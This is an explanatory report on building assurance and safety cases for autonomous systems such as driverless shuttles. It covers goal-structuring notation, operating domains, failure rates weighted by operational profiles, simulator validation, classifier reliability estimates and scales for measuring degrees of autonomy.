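# Assurance cases for autonomous systems: combining evidence of capability and autonomy into safety judgements

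## What an assurance case for an autonomous system has to show

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence and stated assumptions, that a system has a required property. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a robot that inspects railway lines, makes decisions without direct human control. Developers write assurance cases for these systems to persuade a regulator, a customer or their own management that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

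An assurance case has claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that someone wants others to accept, such as that a vehicle stops for pedestrians. Evidence is the material that ultimately supports the claim, such as test results, design analyses and records from operation. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) point out in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* that a top claim such as "the system is adequately secure" is usually too vague to test directly. The person writing the case therefore breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one directly.

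The assumptions in an assurance case matter as much as the evidence. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The claim that it detects them holds only if their body heat shows through their clothing, so the case may have to include a restriction on what people wear on site.

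### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases developed in industries where a single accident could kill many people. British nuclear plants were the first to need them. Under a 1965 act, a plant needs a licence before it operates, and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces how the idea spread to other industries through a series of disasters. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974. An accident at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers had to write safety reports on their major-hazard sites. The offshore oil industry followed later, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988. The inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was to require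 operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Britain introduced offshore regulations to that effect in 1992 and similar ones for its railways in 1994.

In all these regimes, the company that creates the risk writes the case, and an independent regulator challenges it and can forbid the activity. Wilkinson thinks the main benefit comes from the work of preparing the case. While writing its own, one platform operator found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. He also reports poor installations whose documents described better conditions than existed on site, which is why regulators inspect sites in person.

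On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules are built around a safety case. The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on tests with a pass mark.

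### A shuttle's safety case, drawn in words

It is hard to see which evidence supports which claim in a long written argument, so researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. It has become the most common way to draw an assurance case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) contains the current definition. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which describes how the lower goals support the one above. A circle holds a solution, which refers to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications.

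An imaginary driverless shuttle will serve as the example here and in later sections. Its setting follows a real one, a Navya shuttle in Las Vegas that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described in *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019). The imaginary shuttle carries up to 15 passengers round a fixed loop of one kilometre in a city centre. It has no steering wheel or pedals, makes only right turns and never exceeds 25 kilometres an hour. It shares the streets with pedestrians, parked cars and delivery trucks. At present an attendant rides along. The operating company wants to take the attendant off and leave a supervisor in a control room, who can order the shuttle to stop but cannot steer it. A much reduced case for that change might look like this:

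- Goal G1: the shuttle is acceptably safe on the loop without an attendant.
  - Context C1: the route, hours, weather and speeds in which it runs.
  - Context C2: "acceptably safe" means fewer injuries per kilometre than human-driven buses cause on the same streets.
  - Strategy S1: argue that the shuttle handles each identified hazard, and that a person can stop it when it does not.
    - Assumption A1: the list of hazards is complete.
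    - Goal G2: the shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian in its path.
      - Solution Sn1: results of track tests and simulated crossings.
      - Solution Sn2: the log of trips with an attendant aboard.
    - Goal G3: the shuttle avoids or warns a vehicle that reverses towards it (undeveloped).
    - Goal G4: the supervisor can halt the shuttle in time.
      - Solution Sn3: timed trials of the remote stop.

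In the diagram, arrows with solid heads run from G1 through S1 to the three lower goals and on to the evidence. They mean that if G2, G3 and G4 are all true, G1 is true. Arrows with hollow heads link the context and the assumption to the boxes they qualify. The arrows may not form a loop, since a claim would then support itself. A hollow diamond under G3 marks a line of argument that the author has not developed, so a reviewer can see that the case is unfinished.

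A reviewer might also challenge A1. An assumption in GSN is a statement the author deliberately leaves without support, and if the engineers have overlooked a hazard, even perfect evidence for G2 and G4 will not establish G1. The working group says plainly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The same limit applies to the rival notation, Claims, Arguments and Evidence.

### What changes when the driver goes

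Older safety cases could leave out many operating decisions because trained people ran the equipment. An examiner licensing a bus driver tests a few manoeuvres and trusts ordinary human judgement for the rest, such as sounding the horn at a truck backing towards the bus. A driverless shuttle has to make those decisions itself, so its safety case needs a claim about each one and evidence for that claim.

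The protective devices also change. On conventional machinery, tripping a light barrier stops the machine regardless of the circumstances. A mobile robot that steers around a person has to predict where the person is heading, and Adler and Klaes argue that this prediction relies on many hidden assumptions about sensors, obstructed views and how people move. Engineers find these assumptions hard to list, and in an open yard with cyclists they also cannot foresee every kind of moving object.

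Common machine-learned classifiers also have much higher error rates than the failure rates that established safety standards set as targets in their most demanding class. For a protective function, that target is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, while Adler and Klaes (2022) put the classifiers' error rates at between one in ten and one in a thousand. The two rates measure different things, because a vehicle sees a pedestrian in many successive images and one misclassified image need not produce a wrong action. An assurance case therefore has to argue how classification errors relate to dangerous actions, and the traditional standards do not provide that argument.

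Bloomfield and colleagues think that trial mileage alone is unlikely to show that an autonomous system is safe, especially when security threats are considered. Past mileage cannot account for attackers who appear later. They also doubt that compliance alone is enough, because validated standards for autonomous systems were lacking when they wrote. They therefore prefer an argument that can combine compliance, experience and analysis.

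### Capability, autonomy, reliability and safety

Much confusion about autonomous systems comes from treating capability, autonomy, reliability and safety as one property. Capability is how well a system performs a stated task under stated conditions. Degree of autonomy is how far the system decides and acts without a person or independent mechanism able to intervene in time, and engineers have several scales for it. Reliability is the probability that the system performs its task without failure over a stated distance, time or number of demands. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and it depends on which failures occur and their consequences.

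All four diverged within a minute in the Las Vegas shuttle collision. On 8 November 2017, its first day carrying passengers, the shuttle turned into a street where a truck was backing into an alley. According to the manufacturer's incident report, which the NTSB checked against video, the shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres, began to brake at 30 and stopped about three metres away, as programmed. The attendant pressed the emergency stop just before the shuttle came to rest, and he and the passengers waved at the truck driver. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it, injuring no one.

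The shuttle performed well on capability, since it detected the obstacle and stopped for it. A reliability engineer counting failures to stop would have recorded none. There was still a collision, because stopping was not enough to prevent it and the shuttle did nothing else. A human driver would probably have used the horn or backed away.

The degree of autonomy is harder to determine. Two parties nominally supervised the vehicle. The attendant could stop it, but to sound the horn or drive it he needed a hand-held controller, which was kept in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. Staff at the manufacturer's control centre in Lyon could watch in real time. Their equipment also allowed them to drive the shuttle remotely, but they never did because network delay made it unsafe. In practice, the only way a person could readily intervene was to stop the shuttle. According to Heavy Duty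 Trucking, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's backing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away, and that a contributing factor was the attendant not being in a position to take manual control. The operator afterwards told attendants to keep the controller at hand throughout the trip.

A system can also be safe but unreliable. A shuttle that stays at its stop whenever a pigeon lands in front of it is too unreliable to be useful as a bus, though it will injure very few people.

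A safety case therefore needs evidence of both capability and supervision. Suppose two versions of the shuttle each meet 1,000 pedestrians a day. The first is very capable and mishandles one encounter in 100,000, but it has no attendant or remote stop, so an error reaches a pedestrian every 100 days. The second is a poor prototype that mishandles one encounter in 50, or 20 a day, but it halts before each crossing and moves only after an attendant has looked and pressed a button. If the attendant overlooks one in 10,000 of the pedestrians whom the shuttle would have mishandled, an error gets through once every 500 days, a fifth as often as with the first version.

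That comparison depends entirely on the attendant's figure. After some weeks of pressing the same button, he may start to press it out of habit. If he then overlooks one pedestrian in ten, two errors a day get through. Fog could also blind him and the sensors at the same time. The claim that a human checks every action therefore needs its own evidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop that six British regulatory and assurance bodies attended in Manchester in September 2024. The evidence they expected to see included proof that operators can intervene when needed. The participants also listed reduced situational awareness among the problems that human supervision brings.

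### The operating domain

The numbers for both versions of the shuttle come from a particular place. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speed. Car makers call it the operational design domain. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method for building safety cases, uses the term operational domain model for autonomous systems in general.

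Every safety claim is relative to an operating domain, because the evidence, the hazards and the standard of comparison all depend on the domain. Ten thousand kilometres of driving in dry weather provide little evidence about braking on snow. At 25 kilometres an hour, the shuttle faces neither motorway merging nor motorway impact speeds. In a hypothetical case study, *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) sets the target as a lower risk than human drivers cause in comparable operating domains. A national accident rate that includes motorways, country lanes and drunk driving at night would be the wrong comparison for a slow daytime loop. The diagram therefore attaches C1 and C2 to the top goal, G1. Changing either of them makes G1 a different claim, for which the old evidence may be worthless.

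Engineers have to judge how finely to describe the domain. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues argue that the model should list children and adults separately rather than as "people", because they differ in ways that affect safety. Similarly, "door" is too coarse a category for an office robot whose laser sensor may fail to detect a translucent door. But each added distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, until there are too many to get through. Even if the domain's boundary is well drawn, engineers may not think of everything inside it. A city street produces more scenarios than anyone can write down, and those that nobody identifies get no safeguard.

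Narrowing the domain is the simplest way to make a claim easier to support. The planners in Las Vegas chose a route with only right turns, to reduce conflicts with oncoming traffic, and ran the shuttle well below its top speed. Its state licence ruled out severe weather. A narrower domain also makes the system less useful, since the shuttle can't run in a storm.

The imaginary shuttle's domain is its one-kilometre loop with right turns only, in daylight, on a dry or damp road, at up to 25 kilometres an hour, among adults, children, cyclists, parked cars and manoeuvring trucks. Heavy rain, snow, darkness and diversions lie outside it. Because the weather can change during a trip, Hawkins and colleagues split the top claim of a safety case into two claims, that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined context and that it remains so outside it. The second claim covers planned exits,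 such as when a person drives the shuttle back to the depot by hand controller, and unplanned ones, such as when heavy rain starts halfway round the loop. In an unplanned exit, the vehicle usually performs a manoeuvre that brings it to a condition of lower risk, often a halt. The Las Vegas shuttle had already stopped when the truck hit it, so the company has to argue for each stretch of the loop that stopping there is safe.

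## Turning capability tests into expected failure rates

A safety case must include the rate at which a system will fail on the streets where it will operate, but a test score only describes how the system did on the tests that someone chose. To turn test results into that rate, engineers have to define a failure, estimate how often the system fails in each kind of situation, and find out how often each kind occurs on those streets.

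### What counts as a failure

The Las Vegas shuttle would have passed a test of whether it stops for trucks, yet a truck hit it. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards like this, which arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken, and attributes them to two causes. A specification insufficiency is a gap or mistake in what the designers required of the whole vehicle or one of its electronic parts. The shuttle's rule of stopping for obstacles had such a gap because it did not cover an obstacle that keeps coming. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit in the parts that carry out the specification, such as a camera that cannot pick out a child against a low sun.

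Testing a system against its specification can find failures to meet the specification, but no amount of such testing will find errors in the specification itself, because the pass mark contains the same errors. It is safer to define failure by outcome. For the imaginary shuttle, a failure is an encounter with another road user that ends in contact, or would have if someone else had not got out of the way.

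That definition leaves out needless braking, which can throw a standing passenger to the floor and should be counted separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats the probabilities of false alarms and misses as two separate unknowns. An assessor can estimate them only if each failure is recorded as one or the other.

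### Weighting each situation by how often it occurs

An operational profile states how often a system meets each of the conditions in its operating domain. Engineers first divide the domain into kinds of situation that do not overlap and that together cover all of it. For each kind *i* they estimate pᵢ, its share of all encounters, and θᵢ, the probability that the system fails in such an encounter. The probability of failure in an encounter picked at random is then

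θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ

where the shares add up to one. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, derive this sum for driverless cars from the law of total probability. Here it is for the shuttle, with invented figures:

| Situation | Share of encounters | Failure rate in the situation | Failures per million encounters of all kinds |
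|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing in plain view | 0.900 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 |
| Cyclist passing or crossing | 0.080 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 |
| Child stepping out between parked cars | 0.019 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 |
| Truck reversing towards the shuttle | 0.001 | 1 in 20 | 50.0 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 53.6 |

At 1,000 encounters a day, the shuttle fails about once every 19 days. It meets a reversing truck only once a day, yet these trucks account for 93% of its failures. If the engineers eliminated every failure with adults, cyclists and children, the shuttle would still fail once every 20 days. If they instead modified it to warn or avoid trucks, so that it failed with one truck in 2,000, it would fail about once every 244 days.

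The total failure rate can also change when the shuttle itself does not. If a supermarket opened on the loop and five trucks a day reversed towards the shuttle instead of one, the shuttle would fail roughly every four days. If the city banned deliveries while the shuttle was running, it would fail every 278 days.

A raw test score is also a weighted sum, but the test's designer sets the weights. A company that ran equal numbers of trials in the four situations could expect a score of about 98.7%. That implies a failure rate of about 1.3%, more than 200 times the rate on the loop, because a quarter of the trials would involve trucks. A test set made up only of adults in plain view would instead understate the failure rate on the loop.

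The mix of inputs also affects the failure rate of software that runs only in a data centre. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With the proportions reversed, about 59% would be correct.

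The shares must also be estimated from evidence. An operator can count situations in a log of trips, but a short log provides little information about rare ones. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, a statistical method that doesn't require the assessor to choose a single prior belief about usage. If *m* of the *M* logged encounters belong to a situation, its expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where *s* is the weight given to prior belief. Suppose two days on the loop produce 2,000 encounters, two of them with reversing trucks. With *s* set to 2, the trucks' share lies between 0.1% and 0.2%, and the shuttle fails once every 10 to 19 days. This range is still too narrow because it accounts for doubt about the prior but not for the chance that deliveries were unusually infrequent on those two days.

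Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, applied the approach to a real detector. They trained it on a large public collection of driving images and counted how many of the labelled pedestrians it found in each combination of weather and time of day. It found 65% of the 24,650 pedestrians overall, 65% in clear daylight and 58% on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk it found five out of 22, from which the method estimates a detection rate of 25%, with wide uncertainty. Those 22 pedestrians make up less than a thousandth of the data, so missing all of them would hardly have changed the overall figure, but the result in fog should matter a good deal to an operator in a foggy port.

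Finer divisions reveal more of these weak spots, but twelve yes-or-no conditions already produce 4,096 situations, and most will have few or no observations. Herd and colleagues also count every missed pedestrian equally, whether near and fully visible or distant and half hidden.

A more serious problem is that the table leaves out situations nobody thought to list. Because the listed shares add up to one, the weighted sum gives these situations a probability of zero. ISO (2022) sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The weighted sum covers only the known ones. Engineers have to search for the unknown hazardous ones, and they cannot quantify those they have not found.

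### Choosing which scenarios to test

One way to estimate the failure rates is to drive the loop and wait for failures, but this takes a long time because most encounters are easy. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, argues in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that failures tend to occur in unusual combinations of conditions, while standard testing spends most of its budget on uneventful runs. Scenario-based testing instead stages the difficult encounters.

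Engineers describe a scenario at several levels of detail. A functional scenario uses ordinary language, such as "a truck reverses towards the shuttle". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, for instance a truck that starts between 5 and 45 metres away and reverses at 2 to 10 kilometres an hour. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so the team can run it as a test. Because the values vary continuously, no team can run every concrete scenario, so teams often stop when they meet a coverage criterion, such as one test in every combination of distance band and speed band.

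Zhao and colleagues object that coverage does not yield a failure rate. A team can fill every band, fix every fault it finds and still not know how likely the next random encounter is to go wrong. The width of the bands is also arbitrary. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Testers can remove many faults of that kind without making the system noticeably safer.

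Staging scenarios also does not always find faults sooner than ordinary driving. Suppose the budget is 400 encounters and the shuttle's only fault is the truck problem. Ordinary driving would probably include no reversing truck, and has a 2% chance of revealing the fault. Staging 100 encounters for each of the four situations raises the chance to over 99%. If the only fault is instead one that affects one adult in 1,000, ordinary driving includes about 360 adults and has a 30% chance of revealing it, while the staged programme includes only 100 adults and has a chance of less than 10%. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in general, staging is more likely to reveal a fault when the faulty situation is rarer in operation than in the test plan, and less likely when it is more common. However, testers do not know beforehand which situation has the fault.

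Staged tests can still supply the θᵢ in the sum if the team corrects for how it chose the test conditions. Suppose it runs 100 truck tests and starts half of them with the truck less than ten metres away, although only a tenth of real reversing trucks start that close. The shuttle fails in 25 of the 50 close starts and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 25%. Weighting the close starts by their real share gives 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, which is the one in 20 in the table. This correction, called importance sampling, needs an operational profile within each situation as well as across situations.

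### From the simulator to the street

No track test can establish a rate of one in a million, so figures like those for adults in plain view have to come largely from simulation. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) name three problems with physical testing besides its slowness: limited control of conditions, limited insight into the model, and poor repeatability. On a track, the team cannot create a low sun at ten in the morning. When the shuttle brakes late, the engineers cannot see what in the neural network caused it. If they run the test again, the light has shifted and the dummy child swings a little differently, so a pass may not mean that they have fixed anything.

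Simulators help most with the first problem and substantially with the third, although some also give different results on identical runs. They help less with the second, because a network is as hard to interpret in a simulator as on a street. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), recommends that developers justify the role of each kind of simulation, the software that runs it and any changes they made to the vehicle's behaviour to suit the simulation. If repeated tests give different results, the assessor should place less confidence in them.

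The remaining difficulty is the reality gap, the difference between what happens in the simulator and what happens on the road. Simulator artefacts can cause false alarms, which make engineers waste time on faults the vehicle does not have. It is much worse for a safety case if the simulator is easier than real driving, because it then hides failures and creates false confidence.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and physical tests. They separate six parts of a test that can each be real or simulated: the scene, the other road users, the sensing, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, the steering and brakes, and the computer with its driving software. A test of a real shuttle on an empty track with simulated pedestrians, for example, mixes the two. Such a test may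 be good evidence about braking distance but poor evidence about whether the cameras see children. Three quarters of the studies try to narrow the gap, mostly by making scenes, road users or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 of the 235 report more than one family of measurements, such as image quality together with driving behaviour. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that a smaller discrepancy does not by itself establish that a simulated test and a physical one would reach the same verdict. A safety case that relies on more realistic simulation therefore also needs evidence that the verdicts agree.

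Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by directly comparing its failure rate with the rate on the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates lie within two percentage points of each other. The samples give only 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low. The engineers then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and just passes. Finally, they run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 3.0%.

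That narrow interval describes the simulator, and the road estimate of 3.4% lies outside it. The check shows only that the simulator and road rates agree to within two percentage points, which is a wide tolerance for a rate of about 3%. The check also depends on near misses being fairly common. If it used crashes instead, 500 road scenarios would normally contain none and the simulator might well show none either, so their agreement would be almost no evidence that the simulator is accurate. Zhao and colleagues accept this. They regard a failed check as informative, but they want a pass backed by separate evidence about the simulator's physical models and how its makers developed it.

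Another method uses real trials to correct the simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robot arms. Suppose the shuttle halts properly in 98% of 10,000 simulated crossings. The team repeats 100 of them on the track, where the real shuttle halts in 94 and the simulated shuttle had halted in 97. The simulator overestimates the success rate by three points, so the corrected estimate is 95%, with a confidence interval that reflects the small number of pairs. This works well for ordinary performance, but if the shuttle fails only once in 100,000 crossings, a hundred pairs will almost certainly show no difference to correct.

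Mathematical methods can also bound the gap. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes a limit on the difference between simulated and real motion. The limit depends on the system's current state and the command it receives, and it holds with a stated probability. Tighter limits require sampling the possible states more densely, which is manageable for a vehicle's speed and position but hard to imagine for everything a camera might see on a city street.

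### Estimating a classifier's reliability

A program called a classifier assigns many of the camera's images to categories such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". The usual measure of a classifier is its error rate on a set of test images. If the classifier is based on a neural network, altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can also change the category it assigns. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

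Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the weighted sum on a much finer scale to take this into account. Their first example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to sort points on a square into two classes that might stand for red and green lights. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the square into cells small enough that all points in a cell should belong to the same class. The closest two points from different classes were 0.004013 apart, so the cells have sides of 0.004 and there are 62,500 of them.
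2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, by smoothing the collected data points into a continuous density. This is the operational profile.
3. Draw random points within each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of the profile and add up the results.

Images would require far too many cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile over those numbers, and test only the cells with the largest shares. They did this for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten categories).

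| Data set | Ordinary test error | Average error over cells, unweighted | Error weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

On MNIST, the profile cuts the estimate to about a third, because the network is weakest in cells that seldom occur. On the square, it raises the estimate, because errors cluster along the border between the classes, where the data are also densest. This is why Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn against searching for adversarial examples without a profile, since testers can use up their budget on images that the system will hardly ever receive.

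The method assumes that the collected data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the ordinary test error estimates the same quantity, yet on the square it is almost four times as high as the method's estimate. Either the test error is high by chance or the method is too optimistic there. One possible reason for such optimism is that, in cells with no data, the method treats the network's own majority answer as correct, so it counts consistent errors as correct answers. For the image sets, the estimates may instead be too high. The higher figures come from slightly altered images, which the method assumes are spread evenly around each original, but real changes in lighting or dirt on a lens may look quite different.

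The stated precision should also be treated with caution. For the square, the published upper bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, but putting the published variance into the published formula gives about 0.88%. The formula also assumes that errors in different cells are independent, which the paper acknowledges is hard to justify.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to robots. Dong and colleagues replaced the most frequent cells with a random sample and tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and tanks, and on a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign. They also retrained both robots' networks on adversarial examples, a common way to make networks more robust. This lowered the underwater vehicle's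 estimated error rate, but it cut the average precision of the wheeled robot's detector on ordinary images from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss of that size, which a safety case based on robustness alone would leave out, can outweigh the gain in robustness.

Both versions estimate errors per image, while the shuttle's table requires failures per encounter. Bloomfield and colleagues deny that robustness around single inputs supports a claim about the robustness of the whole system. Dong and colleagues leave the timing of detections and the tracking of objects for later work, but both affect what a misread image leads to. Suppose the shuttle hits a child only if it misreads five images in a row, and it misreads 3.65% of images. If the errors were independent, that would happen about six times in 100 million. But the five images show the same child in the same dark coat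 against the same wall, so if the network misreads the first, it may well misread the rest. The rate of five misreadings in a row could then be close to 3.65%.

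## Measuring how far a system acts without people

The failure rates in the shuttle's table describe what it does on its own. How many of those failures injure someone also depends on whether a person can step in, and engineers describe this with scales of autonomy. Most scales give a system a higher number when people do less. The scales differ in which human work they count: choosing an action, approving it, watching it or taking over when it goes wrong.

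### What the main scales count

Sheridan and Verplank set out the best-known early scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how operators control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Its ten levels divide a single decision between a person and a computer:

1. The person does the whole job, and the computer at most carries out the result.
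2. The computer works out the options.
3. It also suggests one, which the person may ignore.
4. It selects an action, and the person decides whether to take it.
5. It carries out the selected action if the person approves.
6. It tells the person what it is about to do, in time for the person to stop it.
7. It does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. It tells the person only on request.
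9. It tells the person only if it decides that the person should know.
10. It also decides whether to do the job at all.

Time to stop the action matters only at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the six levels that car makers use by how the driving is divided between the driver and the car. At Level 0, the driver does all of it. At Level 1, the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver has to take over when it signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need the driver to take over within its operating domain, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could.

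The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored ALFUS, a framework for military and civilian robots. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, point out that a washing machine does not have a high level of autonomy just because nobody touches it during a wash. ALFUS therefore scores mission complexity and environmental complexity as well as human independence. The measures of human independence include the share of mission time that operators spend interacting with the robot, the share of the plan they write, their workload, and the kind of command they give, from moving a single motor to assigning a whole mission.

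The score on each axis is a weighted average of such measures. The ALFUS working group considered merging the three axes into one index but decided this would probably be too simple. Robots scoring (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) for mission, environment and independence would all total 15, although the second does simple work almost alone and the third does complicated work in easy surroundings. Averages can also mislead within an axis, since a robot that plans well but sees badly would get a middling mission score even though it cannot carry out its plans. Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower score in such cases.

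The same machine can rate differently on these scales. Suppose the imaginary shuttle runs without its attendant, and the supervisor in the control room watches it for ten hours a day and spends six minutes of that time operating the remote stop. On the SAE scale the shuttle is at Level 4, because it does all the driving on its loop and can halt by itself. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale it is at level 7 when it brakes, because the supervisor sees the braking only after it starts. It is at level 6 when it leaves a stop if it announces the departure first and the supervisor can cancel it.

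The shuttle can get almost any ALFUS score for human independence, depending on what counts as interaction. If only operating the stop counts, people interact with the shuttle 1% of the time, which puts it near the top level of 10. But Huang and colleagues suggest that interaction time might include monitoring, which would raise the figure to 100% and give the shuttle no higher a score than a remote-controlled vehicle.

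Autonomy frameworks have also been difficult to apply to real aircraft. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, cite a test in which Clothier, Williams and Perez applied ten frameworks to six unmanned aircraft systems. Only four frameworks could classify all six, and only one did so unambiguously. That framework still could not distinguish an aircraft with unsupervised capabilities from a supervised or purely remote-controlled one.

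### Autonomy as performance above a requirement

Gyagenda and Roth wanted a finer measure for robots that work with no operator at all, which most scales lump together at the top. They reject California's disengagement rate, a count of how often a self-driving test car hands over to its driver, because a company can lower it by choosing easy routes and good weather. Their own framework defines autonomy relative to a task and an operating domain. An assessor first lists the requisite capabilities, without which the robot cannot do the task, and then calculates two ratios for each capability *i*:

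Rᵢ = (required variance of error) / (actual variance of error)

Sᵢ = (required response time) / (actual response time)

R is called reliability, although it measures precision rather than the probability of working without failure. S is responsiveness. If the robot is less precise or slower than required, the ratio counts as zero. Variance grows with the square of the error, so a car that keeps its position to within 4% of the lane width has an R of 1 against a requirement of 4%, and an R of 25 against a requirement of 20%.

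The framework then produces two results. The first is a level of autonomy from 0 to 4:

- Level 4: every capability is precise enough and fast enough throughout the operating domain.
- Level 3: every capability is precise enough everywhere, but some are fast enough only in parts of the domain.
- Level 2: every capability is fast enough everywhere, but some are precise enough only in parts.
- Level 1: both limits apply.
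- Level 0: someone outside controls or supervises the robot.

The second result, which Gyagenda and Roth call the degree of autonomy, is the margin by which the robot exceeds its requirements. For *n* capabilities it is

D = n² / (1/(R₁S₁) + 1/(R₂S₂) + … + 1/(RₙSₙ))

A robot that only just meets every requirement scores *n*. Weak capabilities dominate the sum, so excellence in one area helps little. If all seven of a robot's capabilities were just adequate, making one of them perfect would raise D only from 7 to 8.2. A second version of the formula gives the capabilities different weights.

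The driving case study compares two invented vehicles in a world that has only motorways and built-up areas. The table gives the largest acceptable error and a statistical bound on each vehicle's actual error for the first five capabilities, and success rates for the last two.

| Capability | Required on motorways | Required in built-up areas | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the road | 1.40 m | 0.29 m | 1.00 m | 0.15 m |
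| Position across the road | 0.57 m | 0.29 m | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |
| Heading | 1.5° | 0.5° | 1.0° | 0.3° |
| Speed along the road | 4.1 km/h | 3.0 km/h | 2.0 km/h | 2.0 km/h |
| Speed across the road | 1.0 km/h | 1.4 km/h | 0.7 km/h | 1.0 km/h |
| Object detection | 95% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Local path planning | 95% | 95% | 99% | 98% |

The first five capabilities must update 150 times a second. Vehicle A updates them 200 times a second and vehicle B 160. The last two must update ten times a second, and A updates them 20 times and B 15. For A's position along a motorway, R is (1.40/1.00)², or 1.96, and S is 200/150, which gives a product of 2.61. The reciprocals of A's seven products add up to 1.78, and 49 divided by 1.78 gives a degree of 27.5. B's degree is 23.5 on motorways and 19.2 in built-up areas.

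A is only at level 2, because in built-up areas it fails on heading and on both kinds of position, one of them by a single centimetre. B meets every requirement and is at level 4. Yet A has the higher degree on motorways, because B's speed across the road only just meets the limit and accounts for 45% of B's sum. If B matched A on that capability, its degree would rise to 30.4, above A's. An engineer would want to know about this weakness but could not tell from B's degree of 23.5 which capability is responsible.

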